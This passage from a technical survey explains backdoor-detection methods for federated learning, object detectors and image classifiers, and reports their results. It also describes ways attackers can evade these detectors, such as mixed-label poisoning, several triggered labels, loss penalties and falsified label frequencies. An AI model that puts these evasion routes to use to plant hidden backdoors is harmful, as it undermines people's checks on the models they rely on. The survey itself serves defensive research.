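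The conditions of this test put BaFFLe at a disadvantage. There were only ten clients, and four attackers are more than BaFFLe can tolerate. The window was ten rounds, the length at which BaFFLe had failed completely on FEMNIST. On the image datasets, the attacks began after only ten rounds of training, when honest models still change a lot. The image trigger was a small square, but Andreina and colleagues designed their check for triggers that are natural features of the image.

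BaFFLe did much better in a second test with 20 clients, which sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic. The attack success rate stayed below 10% for every share of attackers from 10% to 40%. But this attack was easy to notice because, under plain averaging with 40% attackers, accuracy on clean questions fell to 10.5%, about the same as random guessing among ten topics. Zhang and colleagues also found BaFFLe more accurate on text than on images when the attack lasted a single round, again because the text backdoors, by their account, disturbed predictions on clean data more. BaFFLe seems to work when a backdoor damages ordinary performance and to become unreliable as the damage gets smaller.

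BaFFLe's premise may fail when client data are very uneven. If few of the clients in a round have pictures of ships, the new model gets worse at recognizing ships. Researchers often create uneven data by drawing each client's mix of classes at random, using a parameter $\alpha$; smaller values make the mixes more uneven. Andreina and colleagues used 0.9. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) used 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with no attackers, and found that accuracy on a class the model had handled well often dropped sharply in the next round. *Flashback* (2024) also tracked per-class accuracy round by round and found the same forgetting.

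The local outlier factor can only partly adapt to this. If per-class errors swing widely in every round, the earlier points are far apart, so honest rounds get ordinary scores but a backdoor no longer stands out. If large swings are rare, BaFFLe is likely to reject the honest rounds that contain them. I expect both problems at an $\alpha$ of 0.1, but none of these studies ran BaFFLe on data that uneven.

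*BackDFL* (2026) tested other backdoor defences in decentralized federated learning, where clients exchange models without a central server. Several became much weaker when the data were uneven, especially those that rely on honest clients sending similar updates. BaFFLe compares rounds rather than clients, but it relies on successive rounds being similar, which uneven data also undermine.

### The cost of rejecting a whole round

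When BaFFLe rejects a model, it also discards the honest clients' work from that round. This matters little if attacks are rare. If 10% of a large client population is malicious and the server picks ten clients per round, about 65% of rounds include at least one attacker. If 40% is malicious, over 99% of rounds do. An attacker whose updates BaFFLe always catches could therefore stop training almost completely. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes this risk as denial of service. In the Yahoo Answers test, BaFFLe's accuracy was three to six points lower than that of Zhang and colleagues' method, which removes individual clients and keeps the rest.

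Checking also takes time and bandwidth. In the CIFAR-10 system a model is about 10 megabytes, and a client that validates a round must download about 200 megabytes of earlier models. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could cut this to a tenth.

Kabir and colleagues also compare against the previous round, but they do so before the server combines all the updates. The server builds candidate models, each from either a cluster of updates or one client's update blended with similar ones. For each class, validating clients measure how much lower the candidate's average loss is than the last global model's. A candidate's score is its smallest reduction in loss across the classes, and the server keeps only the updates used to build the higher-scoring half of the candidates.

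Loss is more sensitive than an error count because it rises when a model's confidence on stop signs drops, even if the model still labels them all correctly. Measuring loss by class also makes uneven data less of a problem. In one test where half of each client's images came from a single class, validators with different main classes agreed almost as closely as validators with the same main class.

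With 40% of clients malicious, label flipping reduced recall for the attacked CIFAR-10 class to 51% under plain averaging. The two versions of FLShield kept it at 81% and 84%, close to the 84% that the server could reach by removing every malicious update. Against a backdoor, they lowered the attack success rate from 66% to under 2%. FLShield also limits the size of each update, so these results can't be attributed to the per-class check alone. The scores of honest and malicious candidates also differed less for the backdoor than for label flipping.

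*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) uses a narrower comparison between rounds to protect a system that recognises road conditions from label flipping. It first infers the likely source and target classes from the last-layer weights. An optional check then discards the new model if recall for the source class has fallen too far, or if the number of source-class images labelled as the target class has risen too much. Tracking two numbers instead of $2K$ avoids noise from the other classes, but it helps only if the inferred classes are correct.

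In the published pseudocode for this check, the server records a model's recall and confusion rate as the baseline for the next round even if it discards the model. If the next model is just as bad and the inferred classes are the same, the server finds no change and accepts it. BaFFLe avoids this by comparing new models only with ones it has accepted.

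## DistScan: label frequencies of object detectors on clean images

Someone who downloads a finished object detector can't compare it with versions from earlier training rounds, as BaFFLe does, but often knows which dataset it was trained on. In August 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues published DistScan, which takes its baseline from that dataset. It compares how often a detector predicts each class on clean images with how common the class was in training. They found that backdoors shift the detector's provisional predictions even when no trigger is present. The detector discards most of these predictions before producing its final output.

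### From thousands of candidates to a few boxes

An object detector marks each object with a labelled box, but it starts with far more candidate boxes than it keeps. Faster R-CNN, the design that Gu and colleagues backdoored, can start with 20,000 candidates, according to *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026). One part of its network picks out regions that probably contain an object, and another scores each region for every class. YOLOv5, a faster design, finds and classifies objects in a single pass.

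Several candidate boxes usually surround the same object, so the detector drops those with low confidence and then removes duplicates. The standard way to remove duplicates is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident box, deletes boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. DistScan examines the candidates before NMS.

The reason an honest detector's candidates should roughly follow its training data lies in the gradient $p_i-y_i$ from the section on label flipping. Suppose the network adds an adjustable constant to the score of each class $c$. Training stops moving that constant when the differences average out to zero over the $n$ training examples:

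$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ic}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_{ic}$$

The left side is the average probability that the network gives to class $c$, and the right side is the share of examples with that label. When a region is too blurred or too empty to classify, the network's predicted probabilities are close to these overall shares. The equality holds only for average probabilities on the training examples. Counts of candidates on new images match the shares less closely, partly because a large object can produce more candidates than a small one.

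### Measuring the difference

DistScan runs the detector on a small set of clean images and collects the candidates. It drops those with a confidence below 0.0005, counts the labels of the rest and divides by the total. This gives a share $P_c$ for each class, which DistScan compares with the training share $Q_c$ by means of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $M_c=(P_c+Q_c)/2$ as the midpoint of the two shares, the divergence is

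$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_c P_c\log_2\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\frac12\sum_c Q_c\log_2\frac{Q_c}{M_c}$$

It is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. These are invented shares for two road-sign detectors:

| | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Divergence from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 30% | 20% | 50% | – |
| Honest detector's candidates | 31% | 21% | 48% | 0.0003 |
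| Suspect detector's candidates | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0.0206 |

For the suspect detector, the midpoints are 27.5%, 27.5% and 45%. The two sums in the formula are 0.0194 and 0.0218, so the divergence is their average, 0.0206. That is about 70 times the honest detector's divergence, although no class has moved by more than 15 percentage points.

The divergence is a single number, so an inspector has to check the individual shares to see which class changed. It also gives less weight to rare classes. Doubling the share of a class that had 1% of the labels adds a tenth as much to the divergence as doubling the share of a class that had 10%, so a backdoor that favours a rare class is harder to notice.

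### What the tests found

Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained 288 Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 detectors on two standard photograph datasets, PASCAL VOC, with 20 classes, and COCO, with 80. For each combination of detector design and dataset, they trained 18 clean detectors and 18 with each of three backdoors. The first backdoor, global misclassification, comes from *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022). It uses a single trigger to make the detector give every object in the image the target label. The other two come from *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). SPONGE floods the output with false detections, and BLINDING makes the detector miss objects.

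DistScan's accuracy averaged 96.99% over the 12 combinations of attack, design and dataset. Half the detectors in each comparison were clean, so guessing would give 50%. DistScan caught 204 of the 216 backdoored detectors. Eight of the 12 misses were on COCO, and the researchers suggest that its many classes, some of which look alike, may make the signal less clear.

Ordinary testing would have had trouble detecting these attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SPONGE and BLINDING lowered mean average precision on clean images by at most 2.6 points out of 100. This measure combines precision and recall into one score per class and averages the scores, so it can hide differences between classes, as overall accuracy can.

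The two other methods did much worse than DistScan. ODSCAN tries to reconstruct a small trigger that turns one particular class into another. None of the three attacks works that way, and ODSCAN flagged nothing. MIA, from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024), looks for disagreement between the two parts of Faster R-CNN. It averaged 68.5% on Faster R-CNN models, compared with 95.8% for DistScan.

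A second round of tests was fairer to the rivals because it included attacks on single objects. It used 360 more detectors in 18 new settings, all on PASCAL VOC, and added two further designs. The researchers reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored detector gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN, and it was the best of the three in every new setting. With 18 detectors of each kind there are 324 pairs, so 0.87 means that the backdoored detector scored higher in about 282 of them. This is good, but well short of what a buyer might expect from the 97% in the first round.

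In the first round, MIA's AUROC against SPONGE on Faster R-CNN was 0.00 on both datasets, which means that every backdoored detector scored lower than every clean one. MIA counts only high disagreement as a sign of a backdoor. Checking for unusually low disagreement as well would have caught all the backdoored detectors.

### Which way the labels move

For attacks with a target class, the shift on clean images mostly goes the same way as the attacker's changes to the training labels:

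| Attack | Change to the labels of poisoned images | Shift in candidates on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Adds a target-class box around the trigger | Target class more frequent |
| Regional or global misclassification | Relabels objects as the target class | Target class more frequent |
| Object disappearance | Deletes the target-class boxes | Target class less frequent |
| SPONGE and BLINDING | None | Many classes change |

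In a disappearance attack, the "target" is the class that the attacker wants the detector to miss.

These changes to the training labels can be large. Chan and colleagues poisoned 30% of the images for both kinds of misclassification. If the attacker relabels every object in 30% of the images, a class that had 5% of the labels ends up with $0.7\times5\%+30\%=33.5\%$. A detector that learned the label frequencies of its training data would tend to predict that class too often, and DistScan may partly be detecting this. Poisoning fewer images should cause a smaller shift.

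SPONGE and BLINDING need another explanation because they do not change the labels. The attacker controls the training and adds loss terms that apply to triggered images. For SPONGE, these terms raise the detector's confidence that a region contains an object and that the object belongs to some class. For BLINDING, they lower the confidence that a region contains an object and spread the class confidence over many classes. The detector uses the same weights on clean images, so some of the effect probably carries over.

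Recall on the target class fell in *BadNets*, but the target label can still become more frequent. Recall depends on which real speed-limit signs the detector finds, while DistScan counts every candidate with that label, including weak and mistaken ones on other objects.

### Why candidates can show what final labels hide

Suppose a clean detector gives a stop sign a confidence of 0.97 for "stop" and 0.0003 for "speed limit", and a backdoor raises the second number to 0.002. The final label is still "stop", so the confusion matrix doesn't change, and neither does the result of any test on the shares of final labels, such as the Stuart–Maxwell test. But the speed-limit score is now above 0.0005, so DistScan counts one more speed-limit candidate. If this happens in many regions, the shares of candidate labels change noticeably even though the detector makes no new mistakes.

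Triggered images show the same competition between labels more strongly. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested a detector with a regional misclassification backdoor and found that over 99% of triggered objects received the target label. For 76% of them, the detector also reported a box with the true label. For these objects, the backdoor had added the target label without removing the true one. On clean images, a much weaker prediction of the target label could remain among the candidates.

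Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested this more directly by varying the confidence cut-off. Raising it from 0.0005 to 0.05 reduced DistScan's average accuracy on Faster R-CNN from 96% to 71% on PASCAL VOC and from 95% to 79% on COCO. Much of the evidence for Faster R-CNN is therefore in candidates with very low confidence. For comparison, Chan and colleagues count a detection only if its confidence is above 0.5. On YOLOv5, DistScan's accuracy fell by 9 points on PASCAL VOC and only 1 on COCO, so the label frequencies of YOLOv5's more confident candidates must shift too.

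Some cut-off is necessary, however. Faster R-CNN lists each region once for every class, so without a cut-off all classes have equal counts and accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy is also sensitive to the cut-off's value. On COCO, raising it from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy on Faster R-CNN from 95% to 68%.

### How far to trust the 97%

In its main results, DistScan set the thresholds separating clean from backdoored detectors using the same detectors it was tested on. On COCO with YOLOv5, the same 18 clean detectors produced one false alarm in the comparison with BLINDING and none in the other two, so the threshold must have depended on the attack. A buyer doesn't know which attack to expect and has to set a single threshold from clean detectors alone, as DistScan also does in an appendix.

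The choice of threshold probably did not inflate the detection rate much. In 11 of the 12 comparisons there were no false alarms, so the threshold was above the divergence of every clean detector. In those 11, flagging any detector with a higher divergence than all 18 clean ones would have caught at least as many backdoors.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain. Under this rule, a new clean detector has a 1 in 19 chance (about 5%) of scoring highest by luck, but if the 18 reference detectors are an unlucky set, the true rate could be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. The clean detectors differed in random seed, learning rate and batch size (the number of images per training step), which makes them better references than copies that differ only in seed. But detectors from unrelated suppliers would differ in many more ways. For instance, a supplier who trained on extra examples of rare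 classes could shift the candidates even if the detector had no backdoor.

The choice of clean images matters even more. For Faster R-CNN, the researchers cropped single objects out of photographs, ten per class, and resized them to a common size. With these crops, DistScan was 97% accurate against SPONGE on PASCAL VOC. With whole photographs, it was 56% accurate, barely better than guessing. Whole photographs worked better for YOLOv5, where crops lowered accuracy against global misclassification on PASCAL VOC from 100% to 72%. The researchers reasonably attribute the difference to training, since the part of Faster R-CNN that assigns classes learns from individual regions, while YOLOv5 learns from whole images. But they compared crops and whole photographs on the detectors they were evaluating, and a buyer with an unfamiliar design and no backdoored examples would have to guess which to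 use.

The crops also weaken the idea that training frequencies can replace a reference model. Each class has ten crops, whereas people are far more common than sheep in PASCAL VOC, so a detector that labelled every crop correctly and produced no other candidates would diverge from its training frequencies. The clean detectors stayed close to their training frequencies, presumably because so many weak candidates reflect the training data more than the object in the crop. Still, an inspector can only learn how much divergence is normal by measuring clean detectors of the same design, and few buyers have any.

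DistScan also requires training frequencies that are known and accurate. A supplier who planted a backdoor could publish frequencies that match the detector's candidates. Even an honest supplier may have the wrong figures, because Chan and colleagues' attacker releases a poisoned dataset online for others to train on. Anyone who counts the labels in that dataset gets the attacker's 33.5% for the target label instead of the original 5%. The comparison might still raise an alarm, since the detector may use the target label less often than 33.5% on clean images, but the shift would seem to be in the opposite direction from the one expected of a misclassification attack.

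None of the attacks in the main tests was designed to evade DistScan. Dunnett and colleagues strengthen their backdoor by adding a penalty to the training loss, and an attacker who controls the loss could add another penalty that keeps the candidates' class shares on clean images near the training frequencies. *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits non-maximum suppression and uses interactions between objects as its trigger. A backdoor that mainly affects which boxes remain after that step might leave the candidates' class shares almost unchanged.

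## Neural Cleanse and its successors: how easily inputs are pushed into each class

DistScan works only if a detector's weak predictions on clean images are uneven. If those look normal too, an inspector can deliberately cause errors and compare how easily inputs are pushed into each class. Wang and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 with Neural Cleanse.

Probing measures how susceptible a model is to changes designed to cause mistakes, unlike an error rate, which measures how often the model is wrong on the inputs it receives.

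The inspector compares each class with the other classes of the same model, so they don't need a separate reference model. This makes sense only if inputs are about equally easy to push into each class of a model without a backdoor, and often they aren't.

### The smallest change that reaches each label

Neural Cleanse considers every label in turn as a possible target class. For a candidate label $t$, it searches for one pattern $\Delta$ that makes the model give nearly all clean images the label $t$ when it is pasted onto them. A mask $m$ has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

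$$A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The search then minimises

$$\sum_x L\big(f_\theta(A(x,m,\Delta)),t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the altered images get the label $t$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises patterns that cover much of the image. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images get that label. Repeating the search for each label gives one mask size per class.

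The smallest mask for the target class should be no larger than the attacker's trigger. In a digit classifier whose trigger was a 4-by-4 white square, the search found a mask of size 12.0, while the real square's size was 16. In two face recognisers that other researchers had backdoored by retuning particular neurons, the masks were about a tenth and a sixth of the size of the real triggers, and were in a different part of the image. The search can therefore show that a class is unusually easy to reach even when it doesn't recover the attacker's trigger.

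To decide whether the smallest mask is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). This is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. If $s_t$ is the mask size for label $t$, the anomaly index is

$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Here are ten invented mask sizes:

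| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 55 | 70 | 48 | 66 | 14 | 58 | 74 | 51 | 60 |
| Distance from median | 3 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 45 | 1 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Anomaly index | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The median size is 59 and the median distance is 7.5, so the denominator is about 11.1. Label 5 has an index of 4.0, and no other label comes near the threshold.

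The mean and the ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. Label 5 would be only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. With ten values, no value can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, however extreme.

### What Neural Cleanse found, and where it broke down

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored classifiers and their six clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. In the backdoored traffic-sign classifier, whose ordinary mistakes had not pointed to the target class, the search flagged only that class.

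The six clean models produced no false alarms, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the search also flagged 23 labels that nobody had attacked.

The rule uses the same threshold for every label, however many there are. Under a normal distribution, 2.3% of values fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. A clean model with ten labels would have about a 21% chance of at least one false flag if the labels were independent, and a clean model with 1,283 labels would average about 29. The clean version of the face recogniser had none, which suggests that mask sizes don't follow a normal distribution closely enough for these estimates to be reliable.

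Large triggers can escape detection because they make the target class's mask as big as the others. On 32-by-32 traffic-sign images, the index fell below the threshold once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. The method could detect larger triggers in the face recogniser, covering up to 39% of the image, because the masks for its other labels were also large.

An attacker can also give many labels their own triggers. If labels 3, 8 and 1 in the example above also had small masks, of sizes 12, 15 and 17, the index for label 5 would fall from 4.0 to 2.3. With a fifth small mask, of size 13 for label 6, it would fall to 0.7, because half the masks would be small and the median would lie between the two groups. In the experiments, the method could detect up to 3 attacked labels out of 10 on digits and 8 out of 43 on traffic signs. The searches still found the small triggers beyond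 those limits, so a person looking at the recovered patterns might have noticed them.

### Searching for each pair of classes

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a single change that moves images from every other class into it. If the attacker trains the trigger to work only on stop signs, such a change may not exist, or may be much larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggested searching each source–target pair separately and did so successfully on one digit classifier. Xiang and colleagues developed a full detector from the same idea.

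For each ordered pair $(s,t)$, their method looks for the smallest single alteration $v$ that moves at least 80% of the images of class $s$ into class $t$. It adds $v$ to each image:

$$\min_v\ \|v\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x+v)=t\big]\ge0.8$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of clean images from class $s$, $\hat y$ is the label the model gives, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ten classes need 90 searches and 100 classes need 9,900, so the method is slow with many classes.

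The detector works with the reciprocal of each alteration's size, $r_{st}=1/\|v_{st}\|_2$, so an unusually easy pair gives an unusually large value. It then asks how likely an honest model would be to produce a largest value this big. Let $G(r)$ be the probability that an ordinary pair has a value of at most $r$. If the pairs are independent, the probability that all $K(K-1)$ of them are at most $r_{\max}$ is $G(r_{\max})$ multiplied by itself that many times. The order-statistic p-value is the probability that at least one is larger:

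$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

Unlike the anomaly index, this p-value corrects for the number of comparisons. With ten classes, $G(r_{\max})$ has to exceed 0.9994 for $p$ to be below 0.05. When $p$ is small, the correction is almost the same as Bonferroni's. It assumes the pairs are independent, which is doubtful because many of them share a class.

The function $G$ has to be estimated from the model under inspection, which may contain a backdoor. With a single target class, at most $K-1$ pairs can be part of the attack, so Xiang and colleagues set aside the $K-1$ largest values and fit a Gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) to the rest. With ten classes, that leaves 81 of the 90 values. The fit accounts for the removal of the largest values. Without this adjustment, the curve would be too narrow, and the largest values in a clean model would look suspicious.

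When a model often confuses two classes, a smaller alteration is enough to push inputs from one into the other. An optional correction estimates how large an alteration would produce the confusion already present on clean images, and adds that estimate to the measured size. An ordinary confusion matrix is therefore useful in probing, since it can show that a pair needs less alteration only because the classes look alike. On CIFAR-10 the correction made little difference, raising detection of one attack from 92% to 96% and leaving the other results unchanged.

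Xiang and colleagues trained 25 backdoored classifiers for each of three attacks, plus 25 clean ones. The backdoored classifiers were at most 0.3 points less accurate on average than the clean ones. When automobiles were the only source class, the basic pairwise method detected 92% of the backdoors, whether the trigger was four altered pixels or a faint chessboard over the whole image. Neural Cleanse with its default settings detected 36% of the four-pixel backdoors and 16% of the chessboard ones. It also wrongly flagged 16% of the clean classifiers, while the pairwise method flagged none. When the attacker used all nine other classes as sources, both methods detected every backdoor.

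### Triggers that misdirect more classes than intended

The same experiments showed that a trigger meant for one source class often works on others. Xiang and colleagues added each single-source trigger to images from the eight classes that were neither source nor target, and found that many of the classifiers assigned the target label to a large share of these images. They call this collateral damage and attribute it to similarities between the source class and the others.

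A backdoor trigger can also move images from classes other than its source class to the target. This collateral damage makes the source class hard to identify. In some tests, the pairwise search identified the right target but the wrong source, and in every such case the trigger moved more than 88% of the images in the wrongly identified class to the target. If detection requires only the right target, the search detected all the chessboard backdoors.

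Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, measured the effect for more kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10, a small patch used on one source class in training misdirected an average of 54% of images from the eight other classes, and a faint chessboard pattern misdirected 58%. A trigger that slightly warps the image misdirected only 4%. The asymmetry towards the target class can be much wider than the attacker intended, but it appears only on triggered images, so it does not directly affect the confusion matrix for clean images.

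An attacker can reduce the collateral damage by also adding the trigger to some images from other classes and leaving their labels correct. This trains the model to respond to the trigger only in images from the source class. When Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of correctly labelled and mislabelled images with the trigger, collateral damage fell from 54% to 25% for the patch and from 36% to 4% for a trigger that alters one pixel. These mixed-label backdoors are also harder to detect.

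### Comparing the largest confidence margins

The pairwise method looks for small additions to an image, and Neural Cleanse for small patches. Each can miss triggers of another kind. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid the problem by not looking for a trigger at all. For each class $c$, they look for the input that makes the model most confident in that class, and record the margin between its score and the next-highest one:

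$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$. The search starts 30 times from random pixels and keeps the best result, which needn't look like a real image. It requires the model's weights but no clean images. (CBD, the noise-based method described earlier, also avoids reconstructing a trigger, but it requires clean images and shadow models.)

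The target class should have the largest margin because a trigger is more consistent than any natural feature. Photos of birds, for example, vary in species, pose and lighting, while the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image. The network can therefore learn to rely heavily on the trigger, which raises the target class's score and lowers the others.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that each class's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $g_c(x)=w_c^\top x$, and that training gives every example a margin of at least $\tau$ over the other classes. A clean source image $x$ and the same image with trigger $v$ then satisfy

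$$w_s^\top x-w_t^\top x\ge\tau,\qquad w_t^\top(x+v)-w_s^\top(x+v)\ge\tau$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $w_t^\top v-w_s^\top v\ge2\tau$. The trigger has to overcome the source image's margin of $\tau$ and then create a margin of $\tau$ in favour of the target. This is only an illustration, because real networks aren't linear and the inequality concerns only the source and target classes.

MM-BD fits a Gamma distribution to all the margins except the largest and computes

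$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

With ten classes, $G(r_{\max})=0.99$ gives a p-value of about 0.09, so a margin that only one ordinary class in a hundred would exceed is not enough to raise an alarm. If $G(r_{\max})=0.999$, the p-value is about 0.009. (The largest of ten values had ten chances to be extreme, so an exponent of 10 would seem more natural, but it would only raise the first figure from 0.086 to 0.096.)

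With ten classes, the fit uses just nine values, which is too few to show much about how often ordinary classes would exceed the 99th percentile. The p-value therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Leaving out the largest value may also cause false alarms, because in a clean model that value is ordinary, and excluding it makes the values seem less spread out than they are.

### MM-BD's results and failures

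Wang and colleagues compared MM-BD with the earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using 30 clean networks and 30 for each attack. A detection counted only if the method also named the right target class. These are the results for attacks with one source class:

| | Neural Cleanse | Pairwise search | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 67% | 100% | 87% |
| One altered pixel | 57% | 93% | 83% |
| BadNets patch | 93% | 23% | 90% |
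| Single-colour patch | 90% | 17% | 77% |
| Blended patch | 37% | 47% | 87% |
| Clean networks wrongly flagged | 43% | 23% | 13% |

The pairwise search was best on the two additive triggers and nearly useless on the opaque patches. MM-BD came second on four of the five triggers but did reasonably well on all of them, which matters to an inspector who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect. MM-BD also took only 27 seconds per network, making it about 11 times as fast as Neural Cleanse.

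MM-BD's false alarm rate of 13% is well above the 5% that its threshold should allow, which the researchers attribute to having only nine values to fit. A stricter threshold of 0.005 removed all the false alarms but lowered the average detection rate over ten attacks from 91% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, where each fit uses 99 values, MM-BD flagged none of the 30 clean networks, while Neural Cleanse flagged 47% of them. MM-BD also detected 90% to 100% of the backdoors in three attacks on that dataset. On traffic signs, it wrongly flagged 10% of clean networks and detected 73% to 100% of backdoors.

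The signal is stronger when the backdoor is more effective. Wang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data in an attack that leaves the labels of poisoned images correct. MM-BD detected 1 of 10 backdoors when the average attack success rate was 11%, 6 of 10 when it was 65%, and all 10 when it was 94%. The method also worked well on spoken commands, classifying all 10 clean and all 10 backdoored networks correctly. It did less well on three-dimensional point clouds, where it wrongly flagged 2 of 10 clean networks and missed 3 of 10 backdoored ones.

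An all-to-all backdoor leaves no ordinary classes to compare against, so the outlier test can't work. The margins still differ from those of clean networks, and in ten all-to-all attacks, a fixed margin threshold separated attacked classes from clean ones almost perfectly. However, an inspector would need clean networks to choose the threshold.

An attacker who controls training can penalise the target class's margin and raise those of the other classes. Wang and colleagues used this method to train a network with an attack success rate of 96%, clean accuracy of 89% and a p-value of 0.34, far too high for detection. The extra training took almost 11 hours, compared with 35 minutes for ordinary training. That may deter a casual attacker, but it wouldn't stop a company that sells models. The test can also flag networks without backdoors if they were trained on very uneven classes or with an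 unusual penalty.

### Why outlier tests fail with two classes

Many classifiers have only two labels, such as "healthy" and "ill", and then one class has nothing but the other to stand out from. Take Neural Cleanse with any two different mask sizes $a$ and $b$. The median is halfway between them, so both are $|a-b|/2$ from it, and the MAD is also $|a-b|/2$. The anomaly index of each label is therefore

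$$\frac{|a-b|/2}{1.4826\times|a-b|/2}\approx0.67$$

This is true whether the sizes are 50 and 51 or 1 and 1,000, so the method can never flag a two-class model. MM-BD would have to fit its Gamma distribution to a single margin. The pairwise search has the same problem, because it sets aside one of its two pairs.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) proposes examining each class separately. The method finds a very small change that flips one image's label, then tries that change on other images from the same class. The change usually fails on them if the model is clean. In a backdoored model, the smallest change is likely to resemble the trigger, which works on nearly all images in the class. The average success rate on the other images is the class's expected transferability. If this exceeds one half, the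 method flags the other class as a target.

The threshold of one half comes from considering two random images, $X$ and $Y$, from the same class. Let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the probability that neither does. By symmetry, the change for $X$ is as likely to work on $Y$ as the reverse, and that common probability is the expected transferability $T$. Adding the two counts the "both" case twice, so $2T=(1-P_{\text{neither}})+P_{\text{both}}$, or

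$$T=\frac12+\frac12\big(P_{\text{both}}-P_{\text{neither}}\big)$$

If both changes work for 5% of pairs and neither works for 75%, $T$ is 0.15. If a backdoor changes these figures to 80% and 8%, $T$ rises to 0.86. A value above one half means that both changes work more often than both fail.

The threshold doesn't depend on the image size or the number of classes, and Xiang and colleagues report that it worked on six image datasets. The method tests each class separately, so it can also find several backdoors in one model, a case that would weaken an outlier test. It assumes that the changes for two images of a clean class usually fail to transfer. The researchers prove that $T$ can't exceed one half in a simplified linear case, but they rely on experiments for real networks. A clean model could break the assumption if a whole class shares a natural weakness.

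### Suppressing a class's ordinary features

A clean class may have a large margin because it looks unlike the others. It can then cause a false alarm, or make a backdoored class with a similar margin look normal. Yang and colleagues address both problems with class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which keeps the search from using a class's ordinary features. Only the target class should then keep a large margin, because it also has the trigger.

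The idea is exact in a linear model where each honest class's weights are a combination of its own training examples. The detector looks for the highest score that an input of length 1 can reach. For example, a distinctive honest class might reach 6, while the target's weights have two orthogonal components, 5 from its ordinary features and 2 from the trigger. The target can then reach only $\sqrt{5^2+2^2}\approx5.4$, so the honest class looks more suspicious. If the input must also be orthogonal to all of the class's own clean examples, the honest class's highest score drops to 0, while the target keeps the 2 from its trigger.

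In a deep network, Yang and colleagues use ten clean images per class to learn which internal features the network needs to recognise that class. They then add a penalty to the detector's search. For MM-BD, the search for each candidate class $t$ becomes

$$\min_x\ -\Big[g_t(x)-\max_{k\neq t}g_k(x)\Big]+\lambda C_t(x)$$

where $C_t(x)$ measures how closely the input's internal features match the ordinary features of class $t$. It is the average cosine similarity with the class's clean images, with negative values set to zero. The same penalty can be added to Neural Cleanse or the pairwise search.

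For their tests, the researchers used the lowest poisoning rate that still gave an attack success rate of around 90%. For the small patch, this was 0.1% of the training images. They trained ten networks for each attack and ran every detector five times on each. The table covers CIFAR-10 attacks with a single source class:

| Backdoor | Collateral damage | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
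| Small patch | 54% | 66% | 96% |
| Small patch, mixed labels | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| Faint chessboard | 58% | 32% | 78% |
| Faint chessboard, mixed labels | 24% | 0% | 66% |
| One altered pixel | 36% | 68% | 100% |
| One altered pixel, mixed labels | 4% | 20% | 94% |
| Blended patch | 42% | 52% | 84% |
| Blended patch, mixed labels | 6% | 12% | 78% |
| Image warping | 4% | 0% | 20% |
| Different trigger for each image | 26% | 10% | 48% |
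| Reduced colour depth | 3% | 0% | 36% |

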